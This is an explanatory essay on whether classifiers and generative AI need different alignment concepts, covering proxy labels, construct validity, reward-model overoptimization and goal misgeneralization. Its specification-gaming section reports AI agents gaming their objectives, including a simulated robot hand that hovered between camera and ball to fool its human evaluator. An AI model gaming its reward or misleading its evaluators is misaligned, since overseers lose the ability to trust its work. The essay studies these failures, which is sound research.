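# Do classifiers and generative AI systems need different alignment concepts?

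## Classifiers, generative models and what alignment means

AI alignment research aims to get AI systems to do what people want. Its vocabulary developed mostly around systems that write text or take actions. Researchers ask whether such a system intends to help, whether it is honest, whether it flatters its users, and whether the goal it learned in training is the one its designers intended. But many machine learning systems, such as spam filters, credit-scoring models and programs that grade medical images, take an input and return only a label or a number. People who build these systems describe their failures in older terms, such as bad labels, spurious correlations, unreliable probabilities and error rates that differ between groups.

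Whether the two vocabularies describe the same problems depends partly on how the systems work and partly on what "alignment" means, since researchers use the word in at least two senses.

### Two kinds of model

A classifier takes an input and returns either a score or a label from a fixed set. It represents p(y | x), the probability of label y given input x. Suppose a clinic has records of 1,000 skin lesions. Of the 170 with an irregular border, 80 were malignant, and of the 830 with a regular border, 20 were. A classifier that uses only the border needs two numbers from these records, p(malignant | irregular) = 80/170 ≈ 0.47 and p(malignant | regular) = 20/830 ≈ 0.02. A threshold turns the score into a label. For example, the clinic could refer every patient who scores above 0.1.

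A generative model represents a distribution over whole objects, such as texts or images. In this example, each object is a complete lesion record, with border and diagnosis together, and the model assigns four probabilities: 0.81 for regular and benign, 0.09 for irregular and benign, 0.02 for regular and malignant, and 0.08 for irregular and malignant. Sampling from it produces invented records in roughly the same proportions as the archive. The classifier's probabilities can also be calculated from these four numbers. For irregular borders, dividing 0.08 by the total of 0.17 gives 0.47 again. The four numbers can't be calculated from the classifier's two, which carry no information about how common irregular borders are. *Lecture 4 Post-Training and Safety Alignment* (Wang, 2025), a set of university slides, contrasts discriminative models (another name for classifiers), which only have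 to get a decision right, with generative models, which describe a world.

Generative and discriminative models can do the same job. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, trained both from scratch on nine text-classification datasets, in 2,835 runs that varied model size and the number of labelled examples. Among the smallest models, which had one layer, only the discriminative ones kept improving as the data grew. With twelve layers, generative models did better where labelled examples were scarce. These differences are engineering trade-offs. A user who sees only the final label, such as "positive review" or "hate speech", cannot tell which kind of model produced it. If the label wrongs that user, the type of model can hardly determine what sort of wrong it is.

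### Where the line blurs

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are generative because they define a probability distribution over whole texts. But they build each text through a series of classifications over a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model condenses the tokens so far into a vector, uses it to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. The last layer of an ordinary text classifier does the same with labels in place of tokens. For example, after "The mole looks", a toy model might assign probabilities of 0.7 to "benign", 0.2 to "irregular" and 0.1 to "large". If it then assigns 0.9 to ending the sentence after "benign", the whole continuation has probability 0.7 ×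 0.9 = 0.63.

*Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* (Yang, Svete and colleagues, 2025) defines exactly how classifiers and generators are related. It divides a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, into an encoder that turns a string into a sequence of states and an output function that is applied to those states. A classifier and a generator can have the same encoder but different output functions. The classifier's output function uses only the last state and returns one value, while the generator's uses every state and returns a distribution over the next symbol.

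Changing the output function changes what a system can compute. For one idealized kind of transformer, a classifier with real-valued outputs can return only finitely many values, whereas a generator multiplies in a probability at every step and so can give ever smaller values to ever longer strings. A classifier can also assign the value 1 to every string, which a generator cannot do because its probabilities have to sum to 1. These differences are a good reason for the caution Yang and colleagues advise in carrying theorems from one setting to the other. But they concern which functions the systems can compute, and it is hard to see how intent or honesty could depend on that.

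A language model can also do a classifier's job. For example, a user can ask it whether a pathology report describes a malignant lesion, then compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token, ignoring all other tokens. If they are 0.30 and 0.10, the model has in effect answered yes with probability 0.75. Kasa and colleagues tested two ways of classifying text with a language model. In one, the label comes before the text, and the program picks the label that makes the text most probable. In the other, the label comes after the text, and the model predicts it in a single pass. *On Discriminative vs. Generative classifiers* (2026) extends the comparison to action recognition by multimodal language models, which take in images or video as well as text. A generative version spells out the action's name token by token, while a discriminative version classifies from the internal representation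 of one added token. The discriminative version separated similar actions more clearly, such as those whose names share the verb "add".

The reward model is a stranger case. This is a model that developers train on human comparisons to score outputs, and then use to train a generative model. Wang sets out the usual recipe. People find it hard to put a number on the quality of an answer but fairly easy to pick the better of two. So labelers compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a scoring function r on the assumption that answer y₁ beats answer y₂ to prompt x with probability

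P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = sigmoid(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Scores of 3 and 2 imply that the higher-scoring answer wins about 73% of the time. A reinforcement learning algorithm, which adjusts a system by trial and reward, then shifts the generator towards answers that score well. Developers can also skip that training and have the generator write several answers, of which the user sees only the one with the highest score. Either way, a model that has never written a sentence decides which sentences people read.

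A newer method, direct preference optimization, drops the separate scorer. It trains the language model directly on the comparisons, using the same kind of loss as a two-class classifier. An answer's implicit reward depends on how much more probable it has become than it was under the original model, so a single set of weights both generates and scores answers.

### Form, assertion and effects

The terms "classifier" and "generative" describe the form of a system's outputs. It doesn't follow from that form that a generative system is telling somebody something, or that some process has selected its outputs for their effects, though the contrast between the terms tends to suggest both.

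An output is an assertion when it reaches someone as a claim about the world. The figure 0.47 is not an assertion in a log file that nobody opens, but it becomes one when a hospital prints it in a letter to the patient. Fluent text can also lack an audience. The hospital might have a language model write ten thousand synthetic lesion reports purely to train another program. The reports would consist of declarative sentences, but none would be addressed to a person.

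Another separate distinction is whether a system's outputs are selected for their effects. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) observes that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, by default produced understandable sentences that nobody had optimized to achieve anything in particular. Fine-tuning or a well-chosen prompt could make its statements serve a goal. A sales system, for instance, might choose the statement most likely to lead to a sale. Evans and colleagues expect most of the value and most of the danger of AI to come from systems whose statements are selected for a purpose. Scores can be selected for their effects too. If a news site trains a ranking model to maximize clicks, the model outputs only a number for each headline, but training has shaped those numbers by their effect on readers. Selection may also happen while a system runs, if it compares what its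 options would lead to, and formal tests of agency try to detect this.

An invented skin-lesion system, in three forms, helps to keep these matters apart:

- **The classifier** receives a photograph and returns a probability of malignancy, which a dermatologist reads.
- **The chat model** receives the same photograph with a message from the patient, and tells the patient in ordinary sentences what it thinks the lesion is.
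- **The agent** can order a biopsy, a referral or a second photograph in three months, and chooses among them by what it expects each to do for the patient.

All three could share the network that processes the photograph. The chat model differs from the classifier in the form of its output and in its audience, a layperson who may have nobody else to ask. Depending on how the chat model was trained, its sentences may also have been selected for their effects. This is the case if developers tuned it on patients' ratings, and patients may give high ratings to answers that aren't true.

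In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) make a similar distinction between language agents, which can only output text, and delegate agents, which act on a person's behalf. They concede that the distinction isn't sharp, because someone can always connect the text to a system that acts on it. They also use "language agent" broadly, to include plain language models. Under a stricter definition, an agent is a system that would choose differently if it learned that the effects of its choices had changed, and the chat model may or may not be one.

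### Two senses of alignment

In the broad sense, a system is aligned when its behaviour fits what people want. Kenton and colleagues call building such a system the behaviour alignment problem. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) take a similarly wide view in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. They consider an AI system misaligned whenever it chooses behaviour according to a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the people concerned, and they write that problems of fairness and bias in machine learning "are fundamentally alignment problems". Their example is an employer who wants hiring software that discriminates between applicants on ability but not on gender or race.

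Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) reach a similar conclusion from philosophy in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*. They find "social value misalignment" in automated facial analysis that works worse for women and for non-white people, and in racially biased parole recommendations. By this standard, a lesion classifier that misses more cancers on dark skin than on light skin is misaligned, regardless of its goal.

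In the narrow sense, a system is aligned when it is trying to do what its principal wants, the principal being the person or body on whose behalf it works. Kenton and colleagues take this idea, usually called intent alignment, from the researcher Paul Christiano. It separates the intention behind good behaviour from the competence to carry it out. Suppose the lesion agent is trying to do what the clinic wants but orders a needless biopsy because it misjudged a photograph. It is aligned but has made a mistake. If it instead orders biopsies because they bring in revenue, when the clinic wants healthy patients, it is misaligned even when every biopsy happens to be warranted.

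Evans and colleagues also use "alignment" in the narrow sense, and accept that a system needs intentions and goals in some meaningful sense to be intent-aligned. They contrast this with truthfulness, or saying what is true, which even a fairly simple, tool-like system can manage. On this reading, the lesion classifier is neither aligned nor misaligned, because it has no intentions or goals in the relevant sense. Kenton and colleagues were unsure in 2021 whether even the language models of the day had intent. Nobody knew how to define intent mathematically for an AI system, and asking the system would not help without some prior reason to trust its answer.

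The broad sense covers every system, so it risks meaning only "works properly". A blurred photograph and an archive with hardly any dark-skinned patients both lead to behaviour that people do not want, but the first calls for a better camera and the second for different data. The narrow sense picks out a failure that greater competence would make worse, since a more capable agent with the wrong aim does more damage, but it leaves us needing another word for the classifier's failures. Some of the disagreement over whether classifiers raise alignment problems is therefore about what the word means. Someone who calls fairness an alignment problem and someone who denies that a classifier can be misaligned may agree on every fact about the classifier.

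### Three objectives and the gaps between them

A scheme from Pedro Ortega and colleagues partly avoids the verbal dispute because it describes failures without attributing intentions to the system. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) presents the scheme as three objectives. The ideal objective is the good behaviour the designers have in mind (their "wishes"). The design objective is what they actually use to build the system (the "blueprint"), such as a reward function or a set of labels with a measure of error. The revealed objective is whatever best describes what the system then does.

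For the lesion classifier, the ideal objective might be to flag every lesion that would harm the patient if left alone. The design objective might be to match the diagnoses in the clinic's archive. These objectives differ because the archive records pathologists' diagnoses, and some lesions they called malignant might never have harmed anyone. A mismatch between what the designers want and the objective they train on is misspecification, and *Goal Misgeneralization* gives "outer misalignment" as the usual name for it.

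The design and revealed objectives can differ even when every label is right. If most of the malignant lesions in the archive came from one hospital whose camera adds a bluish tint, "flag malignant lesions" and "flag bluish photographs" would fit the training data almost equally well. The classifier may have learned either, and nobody would find out which until the inputs changed, which something as small as a new camera could cause. Such a difference between the inputs in training and those in use is called a distribution shift.

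This second gap is called inner misalignment, a term that also has a wide and a narrow reading. Kenton and colleagues explain inner alignment through models that are themselves optimizers, with an objective of their own that may differ from the training objective. A lesion classifier that maps pixels to a probability in one pass is not obviously an optimizer. *Goal Misgeneralization* does not require internal search, but it does require the system to competently pursue an unintended goal, so whether a tint-detecting classifier qualifies depends on how strictly one defines "goal". The gap exists on either reading, because it requires only a training objective and a record of behaviour, and all three forms of the lesion system have both.

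### Three candidate answers

One view is that the same alignment concepts apply to both classifiers and generative systems. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield support this view directly, and the three objectives also support it, because they apply unchanged to a spam filter and a robot. If it is right, the lesion classifier, the chat model and the agent fail in the same ways, though the damage may grow from one to the next. It would also mean that older research on classifiers already covers much of what alignment researchers later described in new terms.

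The rival view is that each kind of system needs its own alignment concept. Evans and colleagues exclude image classifiers from their discussion of truthful AI, which concerns systems with general competence in language. Gabriel and Ghazavi put biased algorithms and AI safety under one heading, but they also point to questions that make little sense for simpler technologies. For example, one can ask whether an artificial agent is compassionate, based on how it would behave across many different circumstances, but one can ask at most whether the designers of a car or a simple program showed compassion. If such questions are central to alignment, research on classifiers will not have prepared anyone to answer them.

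On a third view, the right concept depends on a system's role, not its output. The reward model is the best early evidence for this. It produces the same kind of output as a classifier, but because it is used in training, its mistakes influence a generator's behaviour in a way that a filed diagnostic score does not. The view can be tested, because it implies that a concept should start or stop applying when people put an unchanged model to a new use, such as when they include the classifier's score of 0.47 in a letter to the patient instead of only showing it to the dermatologist.

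One of the three views may be right about fairness and another about intent. Honesty seems especially hard for the role view to explain. Because of the letter, 0.47 now counts as a statement to the patient, but the letter doesn't show whether the model has information that points to a different number. Someone would have to look inside the model to find out.

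## Proxy labels and misspecified rewards

Misspecification looks like the best candidate for a concept that fits classifiers and generative systems equally well. To train a classifier, a developer needs a recorded target for every past case, but what people care about is seldom recorded. The developer therefore uses a proxy label, a recorded substitute, such as a pathologist's diagnosis in place of the harm a lesion would have done. Designers of agents have a similar difficulty when they write a reward function.

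### How a classifier gets the wrong target

A target can drift far from the original aim without anyone making an obvious mistake. Passi and Barocas (2019) document such a case in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, drawing on the six months one of them spent as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. Its project manager hoped to improve the "quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

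The business team agreed that a good lead was one that brought a dealer business, which came to mean a person the dealer could finance. Because dealers had different rules, the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to approve the loan. But few dealers shared their decisions with CarCorp, so the team turned to credit scores. It had approximate scores for about 10% of its leads and hoped to predict the rest. Market research and word of mouth suggested that people above 500 had a much better chance of approval, so the task changed again, to classifying people as above or below 500. Many of the recorded score ranges straddled 500. The models did little better than chance on those, and the company halted the project.

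Passi and Barocas call this a chain of proxies. Credit scores stood in for dealers' decisions, which stood in for whether a person could get finance, which stood in for quality. The changes also had moral consequences that the team never discussed. Matching gives nearly every applicant a chance with some dealer, but it reproduces any biases in the dealers' past decisions. The threshold might lead dealers to consider people they used to pass over, but it shuts out everyone with a score below 500, including some whom a dealer would have financed.

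Ordinary testing won't expose a bad target, because the test data usually come from the same process as the training data. If both use arrests as a proxy for crimes, a model that predicts arrests perfectly will score perfectly, however badly arrests reflect who commits crimes. Finding the error requires a second measure of crime, collected by a different process.

### Health costs as a label for health needs

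Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had such a measure in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, their study of a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which provides dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year. The health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. The algorithm uses a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the program, and the hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling others above the 55th.

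The audit covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. The researchers had each patient's score, later costs, and medical records with diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs. This let them compare the costs and health of Black and White patients with the same score.

Black and White patients with the same score had roughly the same costs, but the Black patients were sicker. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia than White patients with the same score.

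Both results hold because American health care spends, on average, $1,801 less a year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including barriers to care that come with poverty, distrust of the health system and doctors' biases. An accurate prediction of costs therefore understates Black patients' needs. Leaving race out of the inputs did not prevent this, and a more accurate cost model would not have either.

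To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers simulated a program without the gap, replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase is an estimate of the disparity, not a result achieved by changing the label. In a separate experiment, they trained three new predictors on the hospital's data, using the same method but a different label for each. The table describes the patients each predictor placed at or above the 97th percentile.

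| Label used in training | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share but captured somewhat less of the spending. The manufacturer then repeated the audit on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A label that combined health and cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Doctors' judgement had much less effect. The enrolled patients were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that enrolled patients at random within each band of scores, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

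The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because it counts only diagnosed illness. People who see doctors less often probably have more undiagnosed illness, in which case the audit understates the gap. But the laboratory results show a gap in the same direction, and the audit had access to the inputs, the objective and the outcomes together, which few audits of commercial systems have had.

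### Construct validity

Social scientists have long had a vocabulary for such errors, and Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought it to machine learning in *Measurement and Fairness*. A construct is an abstraction that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status, a teacher's effectiveness or a patient's need for care. Measuring it requires assumptions that link it to something observable. Jacobs and Wallach argue that computer scientists tend to treat the construct and its measurement as the same thing, and that many of the harms discussed in the fairness literature come from a mismatch between the two.

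One test is reliability, or whether the measurement stays stable when the construct does. American school districts use "value-added" models to estimate teachers' effectiveness from changes in their students' test scores. One experienced New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is unlikely to have changed that much.

The other test is construct validity, which Jacobs and Wallach divide into seven aspects and treat as a matter of degree. Health costs have some *face validity* as a measure of need, since sicker people tend to cost more. They lack *content validity* because they also reflect access to care. Their *discriminant validity* is in doubt because the scores vary with race in a way that needs do not, and their *predictive validity* is in doubt because patients with equal predicted costs were not equally healthy. *Convergent validity* is agreement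 with other measures, but those measures must also be valid. Two cost-based algorithms could agree closely and both be wrong about need. *Hypothesis validity* is the extent to which the measurements support what researchers already have reason to believe about the construct. *Consequential validity* concerns the effects of using the measurements. In this case, Black patients lost places in a program meant for the sickest.

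An ordinary accuracy test compares a system's revealed objective with its design objective. Construct validity concerns whether the design objective matches the ideal one, which an accuracy test doesn't check. The seven aspects of construct validity also apply to measuring instruments other than classifiers. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the framework to language models that judge other models' text. It would apply equally to a reward model, where the construct is the quality of an answer and the measurement comes from labelers' comparisons. Which labelers' judgement should count is a further question.

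### Specification gaming

Alignment researchers came to the problem through agents that earned high rewards in unintended ways. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects around 60 examples of behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the block over instead of stacking it. In another, a boat in a racing game earned points for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to circle the same few blocks without finishing the race.

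Rudner and Toner's *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (2021) discusses the boat alongside a classifier that Amazon developed to rate job applicants' résumés from one to five stars. Amazon trained it on the résumés of people the company had hired. After several months, engineers found that it gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". The designers wanted high ratings for strong candidates, but the training target was similarity to past hires. Rudner and Toner treat both cases as failures of specification, the task of conveying to a system what its designers want it to do.

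There is a good case that these are one problem under two names. The cost predictor and the boat both did well by the objective they were trained on, so neither failure was one of competence. The remedy is also the same. Obermeyer and colleagues kept the training method and replaced the label, while Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification of the task and not the learning algorithm. (Systems can also go wrong when every label is right, but that is a separate failure.)

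Proxy labels and misspecified rewards also have the same causes. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a reward function to a contract, which can never cover every circumstance. A contract to deliver peas on Tuesday may omit what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop, and the parties will leave out any condition that a court couldn't verify. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Their account also fits CarCorp's classifier well. The CarCorp team could not train on dealers' decisions that it had no record of, and it would not buy better data without knowing whether they would help.

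"Misspecification" therefore describes the gap between the ideal and the design objective in both kinds of system. The fairness researchers arguably had the better diagnostic tools. The cost predictor reproduced a gap between costs and needs that existed before anyone built it. The Lego arm, however, created a gap through its own behavior. The height of the block's bottom face was a reasonable measure of stacking until the arm began trying different actions.

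### Searching for high scores

A classifier labels whatever inputs it receives, whereas optimization pushes a generator or agent to produce outputs that score well, either because they are good or because they exploit an error in the score. Alignment researchers often quote an adage about this problem, Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Choosing the output with the highest proxy score also favors outputs whose value the proxy overestimates. Suppose that each output's score is the sum of its true value and an error, both drawn independently from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The score then has a standard deviation of √2, and a randomly chosen output has an expected error of 0. If we instead draw 100 outputs and keep the one with the highest score, that score averages about 3.55, because the largest of 100 standard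 normal draws averages about 2.51, and 2.51 × √2 ≈ 3.55. Value and error have equal variance, so on average each contributes half of the highest score, or about 1.77. The selected output's score is therefore twice its expected true value, even though the proxy is accurate on average for a random output.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for this setting. If both means are zero,

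expected true value = score × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error)).

With an error variance of 4 instead of 1, only a fifth of the winning score would be real.

This kind of selection wastes effort but does no harm, because the true value still rises with the score, just more slowly. The true value falls only if the errors are of a different kind. Suppose one output in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the scorer and scores 10 although its true value is −1. The other outputs behave as before.

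| Outputs drawn | Chance that at least one exploits the flaw | Expected true value of the winner | The same without the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.07 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.51 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.21 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | −1.00 | 2.72 |

A test on a few hundred random outputs would probably miss the flaw, but a search through 10,000 would almost certainly find it. Krakovna and colleagues make the related point that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate, unintended solution that a poorer one would miss, so getting the specification right matters more as algorithms improve.

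Classifiers also involve selection, since the hospital chose patients by their scores. In the model with normal errors, the top 3% of cases have an average error of about 1.60, close to the figure for the best of 100. Some patients are in the care program because their costs overstated their needs. But the hospital cannot draw 10,000 more patients for each place until one has an extreme score. Its patients also come from much the same population as those in the audit, so auditors can measure how wrong the scores are for the patients selected. Optimization against a reward model, by contrast, can produce outputs of a type that did not exist when anyone tested the reward model.

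An agent may also be able to interfere with the measurement. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was trained with human feedback to grasp a ball. It hovered between the camera and the ball, so the human evaluator believed it had succeeded. They also imagine a traffic system that earns a high reward by nudging users towards destinations that are easier to reach. A model that predicts next year's medical costs from last year's claims has no comparable way to influence its own training labels.

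### Over-optimization of reward models

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured the effect in language models. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and called its scores "gold". They used these scores to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. Finally, they optimized a generator against each smaller model while tracking the gold score.

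The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the small model's score went on rising. They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the generator's distribution has moved from where it started. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gold score under best-of-n selection followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α captures the initial gain per unit of distance and β the damage from over-optimization. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after looking at selections from up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula. Since independent normal errors could never make the gold score fall, they concluded that the reward models must have had errors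 of some other kind. A tendency to favour agreeable answers might be one.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the damage. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. This is some evidence against the idea that more capable systems exploit a proxy more, although a larger generator does not necessarily search more effectively.

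Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how far one can safely optimize with a given amount of data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion on up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that the developers allow. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit. The formula fitted their measurements closely, explaining 97% to 99% of the variance, and it matches a simple theoretical model in which a developer picks among normally distributed rewards on the basis of comparisons between them.

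Collecting more data raises the upper bound on the gain only slowly, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If every answer in the theoretical model is a candidate for every prompt, the bound is 3.9 standard deviations with 1,000 comparisons and 5.4 with a million, an increase of less than 40% for a thousand times as much data. Developers who optimize beyond what the data support risk over-optimizing against the proxy. Both studies use one model as the standard for another, so they show how two scorers diverge under optimization. The gap between a reward model and what people value could be larger, because human labelers also make mistakes.

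### When people search against a classifier

One reply is that people constantly search for ways to get the label they want from a classifier. Spammers reword their messages until the filter lets them through. Computer scientists call this strategic classification, a term from Moritz Hardt and colleagues, who modelled it as a game in which a designer commits to a classifier and people then change their features, at some cost to themselves, to get the label they want. The value-added scores for teachers are an example from outside computing. Jacobs and Wallach report that once districts used the scores to distribute resources and decide who kept their job, schools manipulated the scores and teachers taught to the test.

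This reply refutes any claim that only generative systems suffer from over-optimization. Search still matters, because these classifiers had an additional problem once people started adapting to them. The amount of search also differs. A loan applicant can try only a few changes, each of which takes time or money, while Gao and colleagues could draw 60,000 answers to a prompt. Some of what people do to raise a score also raises the true value, as when an applicant becomes a safer borrower by paying off a debt.

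Whether anyone optimizes against the lesion classifier's score depends on how it is used. When a dermatologist photographs each lesion once and reads the score, nobody is searching for a high score. Suppose instead that an insurer pays for a biopsy only if the score is above 0.1, and a clinic responds by photographing each lesion ten times and submitting the picture that scores highest. If each photograph adds an independent standard normal error to the score (before its conversion to a probability), the submitted picture has an expected error of about 1.54. The lesion is the same in all ten photographs, so the gain comes entirely from error. Choosing the highest-scoring photograph exploits the classifier's errors in the same way that best-of-n selection exploits a reward model's, without changing the classifier's weights.

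## Goal misgeneralization and shortcut learning

With the bluish photographs from one hospital, a classifier could learn the wrong rule from correct labels. A simpler example lets us quantify the failure. Suppose an archive holds 1,000 correctly labelled photographs, 500 of malignant lesions and 500 of benign ones. Doctors laid a ruler beside every malignant lesion to record its size, but beside none of the benign ones. Judging the lesion and looking for the ruler now fit the data equally well. If judging the lesion never errs, the two rules compare as follows.

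| Photographs | "Judge the lesion" | "Find the ruler" |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 100% | 100% |
| New photographs from the same archive | 100% | 100% |
| Rulers in a random half of the photographs | 100% | 50% |
| Rulers beside benign lesions only | 100% | 0% |

An ordinary accuracy test covers only the first two rows, so it can't show which rule the network learned. In a similar real case, according to *Goal Misgeneralization*, the developers of a skin-lesion classifier noticed that it was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the photograph included a ruler.

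Researchers who work on classifiers use the term "shortcut" for a rule that works on the training data but fails under other conditions. Alignment researchers studied a similar problem in game-playing agents and described it as learning the wrong goal. Whether that description adds anything to the idea of a shortcut depends on what counts as a goal.

### Shortcuts and underspecification

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training data and on new data from the same distribution, but fails when the distribution changes. They distinguish shortcuts from overfitted rules, which fail even on new data from the same distribution, and from rules that keep working when the distribution changes.

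"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives a toy example of a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than chance once the positions changed. It had learned location. It could also have used shape, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller, and nothing in the training data favoured shape. A convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because its design makes it largely insensitive to position.

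The underlying condition is called underspecification, a term that D'Amour and colleagues applied to machine learning in 2020. A deep network can learn many patterns that explain its training data equally well, so practitioners may have to supply further information to choose between them. Wen, Qian and colleagues (2022) demonstrate this cleanly in *Fighting Fire with Fire*. They drew 1,000 training points from the curve 1.5x⁵ + 2x, with x between 0 and 1 and a little noise added. Over that range the curve 1.5x⁴ + 2x is never more than about 0.12 away, but at x = 2 the two are 24 apart. They then trained networks on the same labels but gave them different extra inputs. A network that received x⁵ learned the true curve, with a typical error of 0.24 when x was between 1 and 2. A network that received x⁴ fitted the training points about as well but learned the other curve, with a typical error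 of 9.06 over the same range.

More data of the same kind doesn't remove the problem. Geirhos and colleagues point out that large datasets still contain systematic biases. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that far more predictors fit any finite sample than just the correct ones, so inputs that trigger misgeneralization will persist as models and datasets grow.

It is harder to predict which rule a network will end up with. For a simplified model of training, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that the network at first learns the spurious feature faster than the intended one, but this early advantage may not last. In *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026), networks had to predict whether the sum of a list of integers was odd or even, and could take a shortcut by checking only the largest integer. Raising the share of training examples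 on which the shortcut worked from 50% to 90% made large enough models more likely to learn the real task. The paper suggests that the shortcut soon solves most examples so well that they stop influencing training. Presumably, the examples on which the shortcut fails then drive the rest of training.

### The coin and the anti-expert

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, an agent starts at the left of each level and has to dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the hazards and ran to the end of the level, mostly ignoring the coin.

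The agents did sometimes collect the coin, but apparently by accident. When *Goal Misgeneralization* repeated the experiment, an agent's average reward hardly changed if the coin was invisible. In another replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The difference could come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether "move right" or "go to the wall" better described the agent's unintended goal, since both lead to the same behaviour on ordinary levels. They made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time, which favours "move right".

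A second experiment used an agent that other researchers had built for a different purpose. The agent moves through a simulated 3D world and has to visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know in advance. It gains reward for each correct visit and loses reward for each wrong one. During training, a partner bot often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. *Goal Misgeneralization* replaced this partner with an "anti-expert" that always chose a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway and kept losing reward, even though it could observe its past reward. It ended with far less reward than an agent that moved at random.

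When the researchers also turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. They count this as a failure of capability, unlike the case where the agent followed the anti-expert and skilfully navigated the obstacles on its way to the wrong spheres.

### Three definitions

*Goal Misgeneralization* gives the broadest definition. Training selects one function from a large family according to its score on the training data. For the lesion classifier, the function maps photographs to labels and the score is accuracy. Misgeneralization is possible when two functions both score well in training but differ on other inputs. Which one training selects depends on the model's inductive biases (its built-in tendency to learn some rules over others) and on chance factors such as the random starting weights.

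The researchers provisionally define a model as capable of a task in some setting if it can be tuned to do the task well there quickly, compared with learning the task from scratch. The tuning could be a change of prompt or a little further training.

On this definition, a goal is any task that the model's behaviour already solves without tuning, so one model can have several goals at once. In training, the ruler-finding classifier has the goals of diagnosing lesions and finding rulers, because its behaviour solves both tasks. When the clinic's habits change, only the goal of finding rulers remains. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model is capable of the intended task in the new setting but its behaviour solves a different one. The model doesn't have to represent a goal internally or "desire" to pursue it.

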